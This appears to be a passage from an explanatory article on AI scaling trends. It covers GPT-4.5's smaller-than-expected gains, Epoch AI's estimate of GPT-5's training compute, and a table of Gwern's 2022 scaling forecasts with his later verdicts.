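GPT-4.5 added to doubts about how far the curves could be extended. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest chat model. On many tests it did better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, but it did much worse in mathematics than o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

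The loss could have fallen exactly as forecast even though customers saw less improvement in GPT-4.5 than they had come to expect. By the 2020 exponent, the 64-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 lowers the loss by 19%. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, the same exponent gives a further reduction of 11%. The difference was that developers now had another use for compute that gave a faster return.

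In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the first time a main GPT release had broken the pattern of ever larger training runs. Epoch AI thought that reinforcement learning after pretraining was giving larger gains per dollar, and that OpenAI had not had time to scale up that method and also train a larger base model. It expected later models to use more compute again. If this is right, GPT-5 is evidence that developers will not always train a larger base model, but it does not show that a larger one would have been no better.

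### Gwern's forecasts of 2022

Gwern returned to the subject in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. His *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* argues that the curves had not bent, and forecasts the next two years. He later added his own verdicts in brackets, some of them in 2025:

| Forecast | Gwern's verdict |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models | Wrong, and his most important error |
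| Neural networks will overtake older methods on data in tables | Largely true |
| The largest image models will resist deceptive inputs without special techniques | Not yet proven, and researchers dropped the question |
| Models that keep training on new data will learn continually without forgetting | Supported by research but not used in practice |
| Simpler networks may replace attention | Still plausible, but they remain worse |
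| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's single model for games, chat and robots, may show broad abilities | Unknown, because Google moved DeepMind to building a rival to ChatGPT |

He blames the first error on ChatGPT, released in November 2022, whose popularity pushed companies to release models they had held back. He adds that nobody at OpenAI had foreseen that popularity either. The claims he could not mark as confirmed, about robustness and continual learning, are the ones that come most directly from the scaling hypothesis. He also suggested that automated mathematics might be close to a sudden advance. That suggestion has held up well, although reinforcement learning and long written reasoning contributed as well as scale.

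He based one forecast on the Chinchilla correction, which showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. He therefore expected Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM to remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. He did not say whether this forecast had held, and it is hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI and several of its competitors no longer publish the sizes of their largest models.
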